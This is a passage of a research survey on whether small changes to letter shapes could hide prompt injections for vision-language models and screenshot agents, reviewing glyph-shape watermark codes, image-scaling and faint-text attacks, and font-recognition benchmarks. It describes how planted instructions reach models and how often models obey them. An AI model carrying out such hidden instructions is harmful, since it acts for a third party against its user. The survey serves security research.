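# Hidden changes to letter shapes as a route for prompt injection into vision-language models

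## What would it take for letter shapes to carry an instruction to a model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to answer questions about scanned letters and PDFs, and to operate computers and phones. To operate a device, the VLM runs as part of a screenshot agent, a system that repeatedly takes an image of the screen as input and chooses a tap or a keystroke. In a prompt injection attack, someone slips instructions into the model's input so that it does something its user never asked for. If the input is a picture of a page, the picture can contain those instructions.

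Small changes to letter shapes can hide a message because hardly anyone compares the curve of each "a" in a bank statement with the "a" in the line above, though a program can. Researchers were hiding messages this way before VLMs existed. Making a model follow an instruction hidden in letter shapes is harder, and tracing a single word from its stored form to the model shows why.

### From character code to pixels

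A computer stores the word "find" as the numbers 102, 105, 110 and 100. These are codes from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, and they contain no information about how the letters look. That comes from the font, which contains a collection of glyphs, the drawn shapes of characters, and a character map. Google Fonts explains that the map links each character's ID to the glyph that displays it by default.

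Rendering converts those codes into a picture. Workshop slides from the Unicode Consortium (2023) divide the process into stages. A layout engine splits the text into lines, another component puts the characters in reading order (which matters for Arabic and Hebrew), a shaping engine chooses glyphs and positions to suit the context, and a rasterizer turns the result into pixels. The word "find" may become four glyphs or three, since many fonts draw "fi" as one joined shape.

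A character's code doesn't determine the shape a font draws for it. The Unicode Consortium, in *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, calls the mapping from characters to glyphs "arbitrary" and leaves the shapes to font makers. A font can hold several versions of "d", or draw something that no reader would recognize as a "d", and still work. ISO/IEC (1998), the international standards bodies, noted in a technical report that people consider characters and glyphs equivalent, and blamed this for a good deal of confusion.

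Many files store character codes alongside the shapes drawn on screen. In a PDF or web page, these codes are called the text layer, and they are what a reader gets by copying and pasting. In a Word document, the codes are the text. A PDF instead picks each shape by a glyph number that has meaning only inside one font, as the software vendor PDF Tools explains in *Why is the extraction of text from a PDF document such a hassle*. An optional table translates glyph numbers back into characters, but some programs leave it out to save space. Because drawing the page doesn't depend on this table, a perfectly legible page may have a text layer that is wrong, or no usable text layer at all. According to an article from the British Computer Society's information retrieval group (BCS IRSG), PDFs look reliable to non-technical users but give text-extraction tools a great deal of trouble.

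A screenshot or scan doesn't keep the text layer. A screenshot copies the pixels as the computer drew them. A scanner measures light reflected from paper, so its image also includes the printer's ink spread and the scanner's own blur. In both cases, the word "find" becomes a pattern of dark and light dots, and any person or program reading it has to work out the word from the shapes.

A screenshot can also contain things the user didn't see. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *(A)I Sees What You Don't* that a phone screenshot captures the whole frame buffer, the memory that holds the image for display. That includes text too faint to notice and pixels hidden by the screen's rounded corners.

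### Two ways to read the picture

One way for a model to read text in an image is through optical character recognition (OCR), which converts the image into characters. A separate program does the conversion and passes the resulting text, such as "find", to a language model, which never receives the image. OCR is designed to turn every version of "a" into the same character code, so a slight variation in shape is lost at this step unless it is large enough to make the program output the wrong letter.

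The other way is a vision encoder, a part of the model that works on the image directly. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that browse the web, describes the usual procedure, in which the model cuts a high-resolution image into small patches and turns it into a sequence of visual tokens. The language part of the model then processes these tokens together with the user's words. No step forces the patches into a fixed alphabet, so some information about letter shape can reach the language part, though the model may not use it. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the accuracy of even plain reading depended on how characters fell into patches.

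*PriMobiBench* (2026), a study of privacy leaks in phone agents, reports that most of these agents use screenshots as their main input and that some also accept an accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons and labels on the screen.

How a system responds to planted commands depends on whether it reads a page as an image or as an OCR transcript. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM, page images that contained a command, and also OCR transcripts of the same pages. The model carried out the command far more often when it came from the transcript, so a finding about one route can't be assumed to hold for the other.

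Both routes start from an image that software may already have altered. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), found that AI systems often shrink large images before the model gets them, and exploited this in several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant. Even where the model has no size limit, the software around it may impose one. Shrinking replaces a group of neighbouring pixels with a single value computed from them. A stroke two pixels thicker than normal is one pixel thicker at half size. At quarter size the difference is half a pixel, which shows only as a slightly different grey. Programs also use different formulas to shrink images, and the same formula can give different results in different software libraries. Whoever made the page usually can't tell which formula or library will be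 used.

Compression is a second filter. Formats such as JPEG save space by discarding fine detail that people tend not to notice, and this is likely to include changes to letters that are small enough to stay hidden.

Resolution matters even for ordinary printed words. Liu and colleagues put a plain command into page images and varied the type size and the image width. Going from the smallest type to the largest raised the rate at which Qwen followed the command by more than 25 percentage points, as did going from the narrowest image to the widest. The coarsest images also lowered the model's question-answering score to 42.2, from 48.7 at the default setting. The difference between two versions of one letter is a much finer detail than a whole word, so it is presumably lost sooner as resolution falls.

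### How page content becomes a command

The idea that a page could carry instructions to a model predates screenshot agents. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for an instruction that a third party plants in content a model will later process. They noticed that once an application fetches web pages or emails for a model, anyone who can write a web page or send an email can write part of the model's input. Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

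The paper described several ways to get injected text to a model. An attacker can leave the text on a public page for a search to retrieve, email it to an assistant that reads the inbox, or trick users into pasting it in themselves. One test used the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page the user was viewing. Instructions on that page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. The paper also predicted that attackers would be able to hide prompts in images once models could accept them.

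Greshake and colleagues argue that a model may follow text it was only supposed to read because retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. They compare having a model process untrusted text to executing arbitrary code. A conventional program keeps its code separate from the files it opens, but a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the fetched document as one natural-language input, and has to infer from wording and position which parts carry authority.

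Developers can tell the model which text is untrusted, with mixed results. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the system prompt instructed each model to treat the document as untrusted, and the user's message marked where the document began and ended. The planted text was an instruction to add a line to the answer, supplied as ordinary text. Haiku 5.5 added the line in about 2% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 94%.

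In *MIRAGE* (a paper on phone agents, unrelated to Dai and colleagues' work of the same name), Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent that perceives the screen as pixels cannot reliably separate trusted parts of the interface from content that other users posted. A system warning and a stranger's comment arrive in the same image, with no label to show which one is trusted.

### Four conditions for a hidden channel

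An instruction hidden in a page must therefore go unnoticed by people and survive capture, which covers the screenshot or scan and any shrinking or compression afterwards. The model must then recover it as words and act on it.

Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. For example, enlarging a mark helps it survive shrinking but makes it easier to see. The attack also needs every condition to hold, so a perfectly hidden message still fails if JPEG compression destroys it. Its chance of success can't be higher than the chance of meeting the least likely condition.

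Altered letter shapes differ most from other hidden text in how the message is recovered. Recovering ordinary words written in very pale ink only requires reading, which VLMs already do. But if the message is in the choice between two nearly identical versions of "a", reading the page correctly gives only the visible text. Recovering the message also requires telling the versions apart and knowing what each one stands for.

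A model can also read an instruction without following it. Liu and colleagues found that models often transcribed a command from a page image, and identified it as a command, without carrying it out. With the same images, the models followed the commands more often when the user's own message authorised instructions from the page. This distinction matters when interpreting published numbers. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the model carried out the planted instruction, which is different from how often a model could copy out hidden words.

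Real systems may add a detector, a program that checks content for planted instructions before or while a model uses it. Attackers can respond with an adaptive attack, one tailored to the defence it faces.

### Five kinds of hidden text

Published techniques for getting text past people and into a machine fall into five kinds:

- Glyph-shape codes store a message in slight variants of letter shapes, and a program that knows which variant stands for which number recovers it, as in Xiao, Zhang and Zheng's *FontCode* (2017).
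- Faint text consists of ordinary words with so little contrast that people overlook them, and the AI browser Comet is one product that turned out to read it.
- Adversarial changes to letters are small alterations, computed to make a model misread what the letters spell.
- Fonts whose shapes disagree with the text layer show people one text while the file stores the codes of another.
- Text that appears when an image is shrunk is absent to the eye at full size and emerges as the software combines neighbouring pixels.

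Only glyph-shape codes and adversarial changes to letters depend on altering the visible letters themselves. A glyph-shape code adds a second message through the letter shapes and leaves the visible words intact, while an adversarial change is meant to make the model read different words from the ones a person sees.

The remaining techniques depend on how the system receives the page. A mismatched font can mislead software that reads the text layer, but a model that gets only a screenshot sees the same shapes as the user. Text that appears when an image is shrunk uses the filter described above to deliver the instruction, so it works only if the system resizes images and the text is designed for its resizing method. Faint text requires the least, only that some contrast remains when the image reaches the model.

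### What "invisible" means

Nearly every paper in this area describes its hidden content as invisible, imperceptible or stealthy. The evidence behind those words varies a lot.

Some researchers have tested how noticeable such attacks are to people. Dai and colleagues altered an image region on a web page rather than letters. They showed 30 people pairs of screenshots, one with their attack and one with an older attack, and asked which looked malicious. People picked the new attack in 22 of 300 comparisons, according to the paper's table; the text gives 8, which is the count against pop-ups alone. Looking less suspicious than a page with a strange pop-up is fairly easy, and because both screenshots in every pair contained an attack, the test doesn't show whether people could have told the altered page from a clean one. Xiao and colleagues had raters compare altered letters with the standard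 font, and claimed only that the changes were unobtrusive, "albeit not fully imperceptible".

Others inferred invisibility from vision research. Zhang and colleagues, who placed faint text over phone screens, ran no test with human subjects. They took their visibility threshold from a 1968 study by Campbell and Robson on how well people see gratings, which are striped patterns. This is a reasonable starting point, but the threshold may not hold for words on a phone, where screen brightness and viewing distance vary. Zhang and colleagues concede that low-opacity text added to saved screenshots can "remain faintly visible upon close inspection". Dai and colleagues similarly confined part of their alteration to dark pixels, on the grounds that human eyes are less sensitive there.

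Trail of Bits says its hidden text is not visible at full resolution and prints the large and small images side by side, but reports no test with viewers. This hardly matters in some of its demonstrations, because the user was not shown the image the model received. The command-line version of Gemini offered no preview, and Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received the shrunken one.

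## How do glyph-shape codes hide a message in ordinary text?

Glyph-shape codes grew out of attempts to catch people who leaked documents. In the early 1990s, publishers were starting to sell documents over computer networks, and they worried that one customer could email a perfect copy to hundreds of others. In *Electronic Marking and Identification Techniques to Discourage Document Copying* (1994, with a journal version in 1995), Brassil, Low and two colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed hiding a different codeword in the layout of each customer's copy. A publisher who found a bootleg could decode the word and look up who had bought the original.

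### Moving lines and words

The simplest version, line-shift coding, moves lines of text slightly up or down. In the tests, every other line stayed in place and the lines between them were shifted. A program then scanned the page and compared the white space above and below each shifted line to tell which way it had moved. Each shifted line holds one bit, and every test page had at least 19 of them, enough for 524,288 different codewords. The researchers report that the technique remained highly reliable when they decoded photocopies.

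Word-shift coding moves words sideways. Readers are less likely to notice a shift in justified text because the gaps between words are already uneven, but that unevenness also means the decoder needs the original spacing to compare with. A companion paper, *Document Identification To Discourage Illicit Copying*, derived decoders that pick the most probable shift in a noisy copy and calculated how often they would be wrong.

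Brassil and colleagues also described an early glyph-shape code they called feature coding, which changes the letters themselves. It lengthens or shortens the upright strokes of letters such as "b", "d" and "h" by a pixel or more. It can hold more data than line shifts because a word often contains two or more suitable strokes, but decoding again requires knowledge of the original.

Brassil and colleagues noted that reliable decoding and minimal visible change are "somewhat conflicting" goals, and every later design has faced the same conflict. They expected line shifts to be the easiest change for readers to notice but the hardest for noise to destroy, because a whole line of text gives the decoder a much longer feature to measure than a single stroke does.

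### A codebook of near-identical letters

FontCode, which Xiao and colleagues developed at Columbia University, stores information in nearly every letter. It starts from a font manifold, a model built from existing fonts that can draw a continuous range of shapes for each character. The manifold is like a map on which each point corresponds to one way of drawing a character. Points near the Times New Roman "a", for example, give shapes that look almost the same as it.

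The researchers needed variants that people would overlook but a program could tell apart, so they filtered the shapes twice. For the human filter, they took 400 shapes of each character from the area around the standard one and recruited raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each question showed two shapes and asked which looked closer to the original. About 200 people rated each character. Four of each rater's 20 questions repeated the same comparison in a different order, to catch people clicking at random. The researchers used the answers to score each shape's similarity to the original and kept only the most similar shapes for the next step.

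For the second filter, the team trained small neural networks to tell images of the remaining shapes apart in pairs, then searched for the largest group in which no pair was confusing. This typically left around 25 shapes. The team then trained another classifier on both computer-drawn letters and photographs of printed ones, and kept the shapes it recognised at least 90% of the time. These shapes form the codebook for that character.

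A letter shape can pass both filters because the classifier's task is easier than the reader's. The classifier receives one letter at a time, enlarged to a standard size, and only has to choose from a short list of known shapes. A reader takes in whole words and has no such list.

Each variant in the codebook has a number. If "a" has ten variants, numbered 0 to 9, then printing an "a" in variant 3 stores a 3. Xiao and colleagues point out that because the numbering is arbitrary, two people could agree on a private order and use it as an encryption key. The lower-case letters of Times New Roman allow about 1.39 × 10²⁵² possible orders. Someone who noticed the altered letters and obtained the public codebook could therefore still be unable to read the message without the key.

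To get the numbers back from a photograph or screenshot, FontCode first runs ordinary OCR to find and identify each letter. It then crops out each letter, converts the crop to pure black and white, resizes it and passes it to a classifier trained for that letter in that font. The classifier gives a probability for each variant, and FontCode takes the number assigned to the most probable one. With a PDF that stores the letters as outlines, FontCode can compare the outlines directly, and the researchers found no errors with this method.

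### Spreading a number over five letters

The classifiers make mistakes on photographs, so the message needs some redundancy. Standard error-correcting codes are a poor fit because they require every position to have the same number of possible values, while letters such as "a" and "t" may have different numbers of variants. Rounding down to a common size wastes capacity. For example, a letter with 30 variants would have to be treated as though it had 16.

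FontCode instead uses the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about 1,700 years old. The program divides the text into blocks of five letters and gives each letter a divisor no larger than its number of variants. No two divisors in a block may share a common factor. Suppose the five divisors are 7, 8, 9, 11 and 13, and the block has to store the number 200. Each letter stores the remainder after dividing 200 by its own divisor:

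| Letter in block | Divisor | Division | Remainder stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 200 = 28 × 7 + 4 | 4 |
| Second | 8 | 200 = 25 × 8 + 0 | 0 |
| Third | 9 | 200 = 22 × 9 + 2 | 2 |
| Fourth | 11 | 200 = 18 × 11 + 2 | 2 |
| Fifth | 13 | 200 = 15 × 13 + 5 | 5 |

The first letter therefore appears as its variant 4, the second as its variant 0, and so on. The three smallest divisors multiply to 504, so a block can store any number from 0 to 503.

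Any three of the five remainders are enough to recover the number. For example, the last three remainders are 2, 2 and 5, for the divisors 9, 11 and 13. The numbers in range that leave remainder 2 when divided by both 9 and 11 are 2, 101, 200, 299, 398 and 497. Divided by 13, these leave 2, 10, 5, 0, 8 and 3, so only 200 fits. Any other three letters also work, because any three of the divisors multiply to at least 504, and two different numbers below 504 can't agree on all three remainders.

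Now suppose a classifier misreads the third letter as variant 3. The program gets 4, 0, 3, 2 and 5, which fits no number in the range, so it looks for the number that matches the most letters. The number 200 still matches four, and no other number can match more than three, so the program recovers 200 despite the error.

Two errors in one block are harder to correct, because several numbers may fit equally well. Xiao and colleagues break such ties with the classifiers' probabilities. They noticed that when a classifier picks the wrong variant, it usually gives the right one a high probability too. They report that, in photographs of text, this method decoded every block with at most two errors, which raised the tolerance from 20% to 40% of the letters in a block.

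That result comes from testing, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. In the example above, the number 256 leaves remainders 4, 0, 4, 3 and 9. If the classifiers misread the third and fourth letters of the block for 200 as 4 and 3, the program gets 4, 0, 4, 3 and 5. This matches 256 in four places and 200 in only three, so there is no tie to break and the program wrongly returns 256. This takes an unlucky pair of errors, and evidently none occurred in the photographs.

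A block with these divisors holds eight bits. Xiao and colleagues put FontCode's average capacity at 1.77 bits per letter of typical English, after error correction. At that rate, a 128-bit checksum, a short code for detecting changes to a document, needs about 73 letters. Ordinary text takes seven or eight bits per character, so a hidden sentence needs a visible text roughly four or five times as long. Most pages have room for that, so capacity is unlikely to prevent someone from hiding a short message.

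### How well FontCode held up

The researchers tested recognition by printing each character many times in randomly chosen variants and taking five photographs under different lighting. Accuracy was above 90% for every character, but they had already discarded any variant that fell below 90% in an earlier check. The photographs also made recognition easier by showing each character at about 220 by 220 pixels, whereas a letter of body text in a desktop screenshot is often only ten or twenty pixels tall.

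Decoding a FontCode message depends heavily on the image's size in pixels. The researchers traced most decoding errors to the conversion of letter outlines into pixels. They say the hidden data survive conversion between file formats "as long as the image is not severely downsampled". FontCode works in practice under good conditions. The team built an iPhone app that photographed a poster, sent the picture to a server and got back a YouTube link hidden in the text.

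Two further studies tested how the altered text looked to people. In the first, 169 raters saw a paragraph in standard Times New Roman and chose which of two others had the closer font. The options included unaltered text, text from FontCode's codebook, text from stricter and looser codebooks, and Helvetica. Raters judged FontCode's paragraphs close to the original, nearly as close as those from the stricter codebook and much closer than those from the looser ones. In the second study, 135 participants compared pairs of paragraphs in four fonts and picked the more attractive one. FontCode's letters scored about as well as the standard letters, while those from a looser codebook scored clearly worse.

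The first study used type between 25 and 60 points, the sizes used for headlines and posters. Large type should make small differences easier to see, so the test was demanding in that respect. But it measured relative similarity, and neither study asked people whether they noticed anything odd while reading a page for its content. This evidence fits the researchers' claim that the changes are unobtrusive rather than invisible.

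FontCode is fragile in other ways. If OCR mistakes one letter for another, the number stored in that letter is lost, and the block may be unrecoverable because the two letters have different capacities. The researchers say this never happened in their experiments. If something covers part of the text, decoding fails because the program can no longer locate the start of each block. The codebook didn't cover bold or italic type. Retyping the text destroys the message, so it might also serve as a defence.

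### Three newer codes

Most work since FontCode has tried to make the hidden data survive more distortion. *FontGuard* (Wong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) creates variants of each character by blending the styles of existing fonts. It trains the program that draws the letters together with the program that decodes them, adding simulated blur, noise, cropping and resizing in between, so that the drawing program learns to make changes the decoder can still detect after such damage. FontGuard stores one to four bits in each character, which requires two versions of the character for one bit and sixteen for four.

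*CoreMark* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses no codebook. Its program finds the main solid band of black pixels in a character, typically a long stroke, and makes it thicker to store a 0 or thinner to store a 1. The decoder compares the thickness with an average from a line of text that the encoder left unmarked. Each character holds one bit, except those with only short strokes, such as commas, which the program skips because they are too easily damaged.

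*TRACE* (2026) stores one bit in a character by moving the end of a stroke. The distance from that endpoint to a nearby reference point is short for 0 and long for 1. A diffusion model, the type of AI model behind many image generators, then redraws the small area around the endpoint. Letters with no stroke ends, such as "o", can't store anything. In a sample of 100 document images, 82.38% of characters were usable on average, so a ten-bit identifier, enough to distinguish 1,024 recipients, takes about 13 characters.

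The table compares the four codes, using 12-point type where a figure exists.

| Code | Capacity | Visibility tests with people | Screenshots | Printed and scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FontCode, Xiao and colleagues | 1.77 bits per letter, after error correction | 169 and 135 raters | No figure for this type size | No figure; above 90% per letter in close-up photographs |
| FontGuard, Wong and colleagues | 1 to 4 bits per character | 24 participants | 98.8% (Times, 1 bit) | Not tested; 82.5% when printed and photographed |
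| CoreMark, Meng and colleagues | 1 bit per selected character | None | 97.3% (Calibri) | 95.8% (Calibri) |
| *TRACE* | 1 bit per usable character | None | 97.5% (Calibri) | 98.3% (Calibri) |

### Surviving screenshots and scanners

For the three newer codes, the percentages give the share of individual bits that the decoder got right, and blind guessing would score 50%. At 97.3%, about one in five eight-bit characters would contain at least one wrong bit if errors fall independently. Meng and colleagues report their figures without error correction, so a usable message would also need spare bits to correct errors, and a one-bit code has little room for them.

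Screenshots are easy to decode because they add no ink spread or camera blur, and all three newer codes recover most bits from them even in small type. CoreMark got 95.3% of bits right in 10-point Calibri and all of them at 22 points and above. It did almost as well after printing and scanning, with 95.3% at 10 points and 98.4% at 24, though the team printed and scanned at 600 dots per inch, a fairly high resolution. *TRACE* did somewhat worse in Times New Roman than in Calibri, with 92.5% at 12 points for both screenshots and scans. Each *TRACE* figure is based on only 120 samples, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little.

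Although CoreMark makes only small changes to letters, Meng and colleagues also recovered every bit after JPEG compression at every level they tried. CoreMark did well when they rescaled the images, too. They tested one kind of damage at a time, but a picture that passes through several pieces of software may suffer more than one.

The codes are much harder to read from a photograph than from a screenshot. When Wong and colleagues photographed a screen showing text in Times, FontGuard recovered 77.9% of bits at 12 points and 95.6% at 32 points. From a screenshot of the 12-point text, it recovered 98.8%. Accuracy also fell as each character stored more bits. In photographs of a screen showing the Chinese font SimSun, it dropped from 91.6% at one bit per character to 62.4% at four, not far above guessing. Under simulated damage or after transmission through the messaging app WeChat, it stayed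 at around 90%. FontGuard's advertised capacity of four bits per character is therefore realistic only when the image arrives in good condition.

Chinese characters also seem to suit these codes better than English letters. Wong and colleagues found that decoding accuracy generally rose with the number of strokes, probably because a complicated character has more places where the decoder can detect changes. FontGuard's average accuracy was 94.2% to 97.4% in three Chinese fonts, compared with 94.0% in Times and 91.2% in Verdana for English letters and digits.

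Comparing results across papers is risky. All three newer papers use an older code called AutoStegaFont as a benchmark. For screenshots of 12-point Calibri, Meng and colleagues report that it recovered 59.0% of bits, while *TRACE* reports 95.0%. Image processing may explain part of the gap, since Meng and colleagues found that converting screenshots to pure black and white lowered AutoStegaFont's accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points. A large difference remains unexplained, and the newer codes could easily rank differently if another group tested them.

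### How visible the changes are

Only one of the three newer papers tested whether people could see the changes. Wong and colleagues showed 24 regular users of Chinese an original sentence above four versions of it and asked which were hard to tell apart from the original. Three versions contained hidden data, and the fourth, without the participants' knowledge, was an unaltered copy. Participants selected FontGuard's version 51.8% of the time and the unaltered copy 58.5% of the time.

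The small gap between those numbers is good evidence that FontGuard's changes are hard to see, even next to the original. The low score for the untouched copy also suggests that people were unsure what they were looking for. The result appears to cover only the one-bit version. Wong and colleagues also call the four-bit version imperceptible, but they support this with sample sentences and a computed similarity score.

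CoreMark and TRACE rely entirely on computed scores. Both use the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is based on the average difference between pixels in two images, and a second measure that compares local structure. For Calibri, CoreMark's peak signal-to-noise ratio was 37.6 decibels, above the 30 that Meng and colleagues describe as commonly accepted. This ratio is a weak guide to what a reader would notice, because most of a printed page is blank paper that doesn't change, which can lower the average difference even if a few letters look wrong.

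FontGuard's results show the conflict that Brassil and colleagues described. Wong and colleagues tested a general version of their system on three fonts not used in its training. When they photographed the fonts on a screen, the one with the largest visible change, by the computed similarity score, kept 89.2% of its bits, the second kept 83.9%, and the one with the smallest change kept 63.4%. In CoreMark, stronger marking likewise improves recovery but slightly lowers image quality.

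### The decoder each code depends on

The designers built all four codes for watermarking and related jobs, such as tracing leaks, storing document information and proving that nobody has altered a text. In these uses, the intended reader has the decoder, and the opponent wants to remove or forge the mark. Meng and colleagues tested CoreMark against tampering by explaining it to three volunteers and asking them to alter marked pages. The decoder still recovered 83.9% of the bits.

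Each decoder works only with its own code. FontCode's needs the right font, the codebook, the order of the variants and the rule for dividing text into blocks. CoreMark's takes a simple measurement without a neural network, but it needs the reference line and a rule for which characters to skip. FontGuard's is a large neural network that first had to be trained to tell fonts apart. When Wong and colleagues skipped that step, training failed completely.

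*TRACE* relies on the encoder and decoder using the same procedure to find the stroke end that holds the bit. When the researchers replaced the procedures for choosing the endpoint and its destination with random selection, accuracy dropped from 100% to 49.95%, about what guessing would give.

A prompt injection hidden in letter shapes could also work only on systems that give the model the page image itself, because OCR converts the page to characters and discards their shapes. *TRACE* leaves OCR out of its tests on the grounds that this conversion destroys the object the watermark was meant to protect. Even with the image, a vision-language model would have to decode the message without the codebook or training that each of these codes supplies to its own decoder.

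## Can a vision-language model read a message coded in letter shapes?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a VLM can read a message coded in letter shapes. Researchers who design glyph-shape codes test them with their own decoders, and published attacks on VLMs hide instructions in other ways. But there are experiments on the separate abilities a VLM would need. It would have to distinguish nearly identical letters, retain the difference instead of treating them as the same letter, and match each variant to what it stands for.

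### Telling fonts apart

Font recognition is a rough proxy for the first ability. It is easier, because two fonts usually differ more from each other than two variants of a letter in a glyph-shape code do. A model that can't tell Arial from Helvetica has little chance of telling apart 25 versions of the Times New Roman "a".

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, tested 15 VLMs on a benchmark called FontBench. They made 250 images of text in 26 fonts and asked the models to identify the font, size, colour and style (regular, bold, italic or bold italic) of the text in each. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

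| Model | Font family | Size | Style | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.8 | 52.4 | 33.6 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.0 | 44.8 | 28.0 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.8 | 39.2 | 28.8 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after extra training on fonts | 52.8 | 60.0 | 30.4 | 100.0 |
| GLM-4.5V | 25.2 | 22.0 | 22.8 | 26.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 models got the colour right at least 89% of the time. The other two, GLM-4.5V and Pixtral-12B, scored close to 25% on everything. Zhou and colleagues think these two weren't using the image for such questions. If so, their scores don't measure how well they can distinguish letter shapes. Scores for font family ranged from 25.2% to 80.8%. Models could usually separate broad categories, such as fonts with serifs and typewriter fonts, but mixed up similar fonts within a category. Glyph-shape codes depend on small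 differences like those between similar fonts.

No model scored above 33.6% on style, which is surprising because bold type is easy to see. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "regular" for 68% to 80% of the images in each of the four styles. The same pattern would appear if some images didn't match their style labels, and Zhou and colleagues do not report testing people on the same questions. The font-family scores are probably more reliable.

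An earlier test, the Font Recognition Benchmark, gave similar results with older models. In *Texture or Semantics?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 13 VLMs to identify 15 common fonts in images. In the easy version, the images showed ordinary sentences, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest without special prompting, at 31%. In the hard version, the text was the name of a font, usually a different one, such as "Times New Roman" printed in Lobster. This imitates the Stroop effect, the trouble people have naming the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. The best score was about 15%, and in 70% of the wrong answers the model gave the font named in the text.

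Part of the difficulty was coming up with the font's name. When Li and colleagues provided a list of the 15 fonts, GPT-4o's score on the easy version rose from 25% to 67%. On the hard version, most of the open models scored at or near 6.67% with the list. A model that always answered with the word in the picture would score 6.67%, because the word matched the font in 15 of the 225 images.

Zhou and colleagues ran the same benchmark on newer models, again with a list of options. Gemini-3-Flash did best, with 56.7% on the easy version and 29.8% on the hard one. GPT-5.2 scored 26.7% on the easy version, far below what Li and colleagues had reported for the older GPT-4o, so the two groups' scores are probably not comparable. In both sets of results, though, nearly every model did worse when the words conflicted with the letter shapes.

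Both benchmarks test whether a model can name a font, but decoding a glyph-shape code only requires telling one variant from another. A VLM might detect that two letters differ without being able to name either font, so these scores may understate what it can perceive.

### Why models miss how words look

Zhou and colleagues mainly blame the training data. The descriptions paired with training images give the wording of any text but rarely describe how it looks, so a VLM has little chance to learn which letter shapes go with which font names. In their tests, larger models did no better. The Qwen2.5-VL models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 51.2%, 47.5% and 51.1% overall.

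They also argue that a model with partial knowledge of fonts would do worse on harder questions, whereas most models scored about the same at every difficulty. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the scores for easy and hard questions include colour, which almost every model gets right. Also, the one model they describe as sensitive to difficulty, Gemini-3-Flash, scored slightly higher on the hard questions (67.1%) than on the easy ones (65.9%).

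Results from extra training are more convincing. Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen models on 3,000 synthetic examples, each with an image, a question and the right answer, adjusting less than half a percent of the weights that would normally be trained. Qwen3-VL-8B improved by 16 points on font family. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 44.4% to 66.4% on size, well above the best model without the extra training. Such brief training is unlikely to teach a model to detect new visual details, so they infer that the vision encoder already picked up the relevant details and that the model learned to report them.

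Style recognition improved by only 1.6 points at most. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the encoder. Recognizing bold type requires comparing a stroke with the font's normal thickness, and they think current patch-based encoders don't support that comparison well. If they are right, models with these encoders would probably struggle to read a code like CoreMark, which stores its bits in stroke thickness. But mislabelled images would explain the lack of improvement equally well.

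These findings suggest that someone could train a VLM to read a glyph-shape code. Wong and colleagues built FontGuard's decoder with a method borrowed from CLIP, a system that learns to match images with text, and many VLMs use vision encoders trained in a similar way. The obstacle therefore seems to be a lack of training more than the design of VLMs. It is still a serious obstacle for an attacker, because a stranger who posts a document online usually cannot train the model that will read it.

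Image quality also affects scores. Gemini-3-Flash, the best model on clean images, lost 17.3 points when Zhou and colleagues blurred the images and 10.2 when they compressed them as JPEGs. Reducing the images to a quarter of their size lowered its score and GPT-5.2's by more than 12 points each. Smaller changes in these tests mean little, since GPT-5.2 scored 59.9% on unaltered images in the main experiment and 53.5% in this one.

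### Reading past small irregularities

A VLM may also correct what it reads. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) produced 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean and altered about 5% of the characters on each page. They scrambled the letters inside some words, or replaced letters with random or similar-looking ones. They then had 15 systems, including ordinary OCR programs, transcribe the pages.

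Some systems changed altered words back into the originals. Lee and colleagues categorized the mistakes that each system made on scrambled English words. olmOCR-2, a VLM specialized for OCR, wrote the original word in 58.6% of its mistakes. Gemini-3-Flash and two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and docTR, never did. Lee and colleagues sometimes describe these figures as shares of all altered words, but that can't be right because their categories don't include correct transcriptions. olmOCR-2 got 4.8% of the scrambled words wrong, so it restored just under 3% of them.

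To find out why this happens, Lee and colleagues examined the internal processing of one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked the model to read it. The model restored 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with lookalike letters, but none of the words made of random letters, which contain no familiar word to restore. Several of its layers gave more attention to an altered word than to the original, so the irregularity did affect the model's internal processing.

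Whether a word was restored depended on how far the change had moved the model's internal representation. Lee and colleagues measured this by comparing the model's activations for the altered and unaltered pages. Of the 20 restored words in this part of the analysis, 19 came from the quarter of cases in which the representation had moved least.

Lee and colleagues swapped whole characters. A glyph-shape code makes a much smaller change, so it would presumably affect the representation even less. The model would most likely output only the visible text.

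These results may not hold for other models or prompts. The internal analysis covers only one small model, and Gemini-3-Flash, which restored no words, was also the best at recognizing fonts, so stronger models may retain more detail. When Lee and colleagues told two Qwen models to copy the text exactly as it appeared, the extra errors caused by the alterations fell by roughly 30% to 50%. A model told to look for irregularities may therefore report more of them, but in an attack someone would have to give it that instruction.

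Altered letters can also make a model misread text without delivering any message. On pages with scrambled words, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the untouched words rose from 0.40% to 2.93%. Changes to letter shapes, if they disturb a model at all, may likewise only make it read worse.

### Two messages in the same letters

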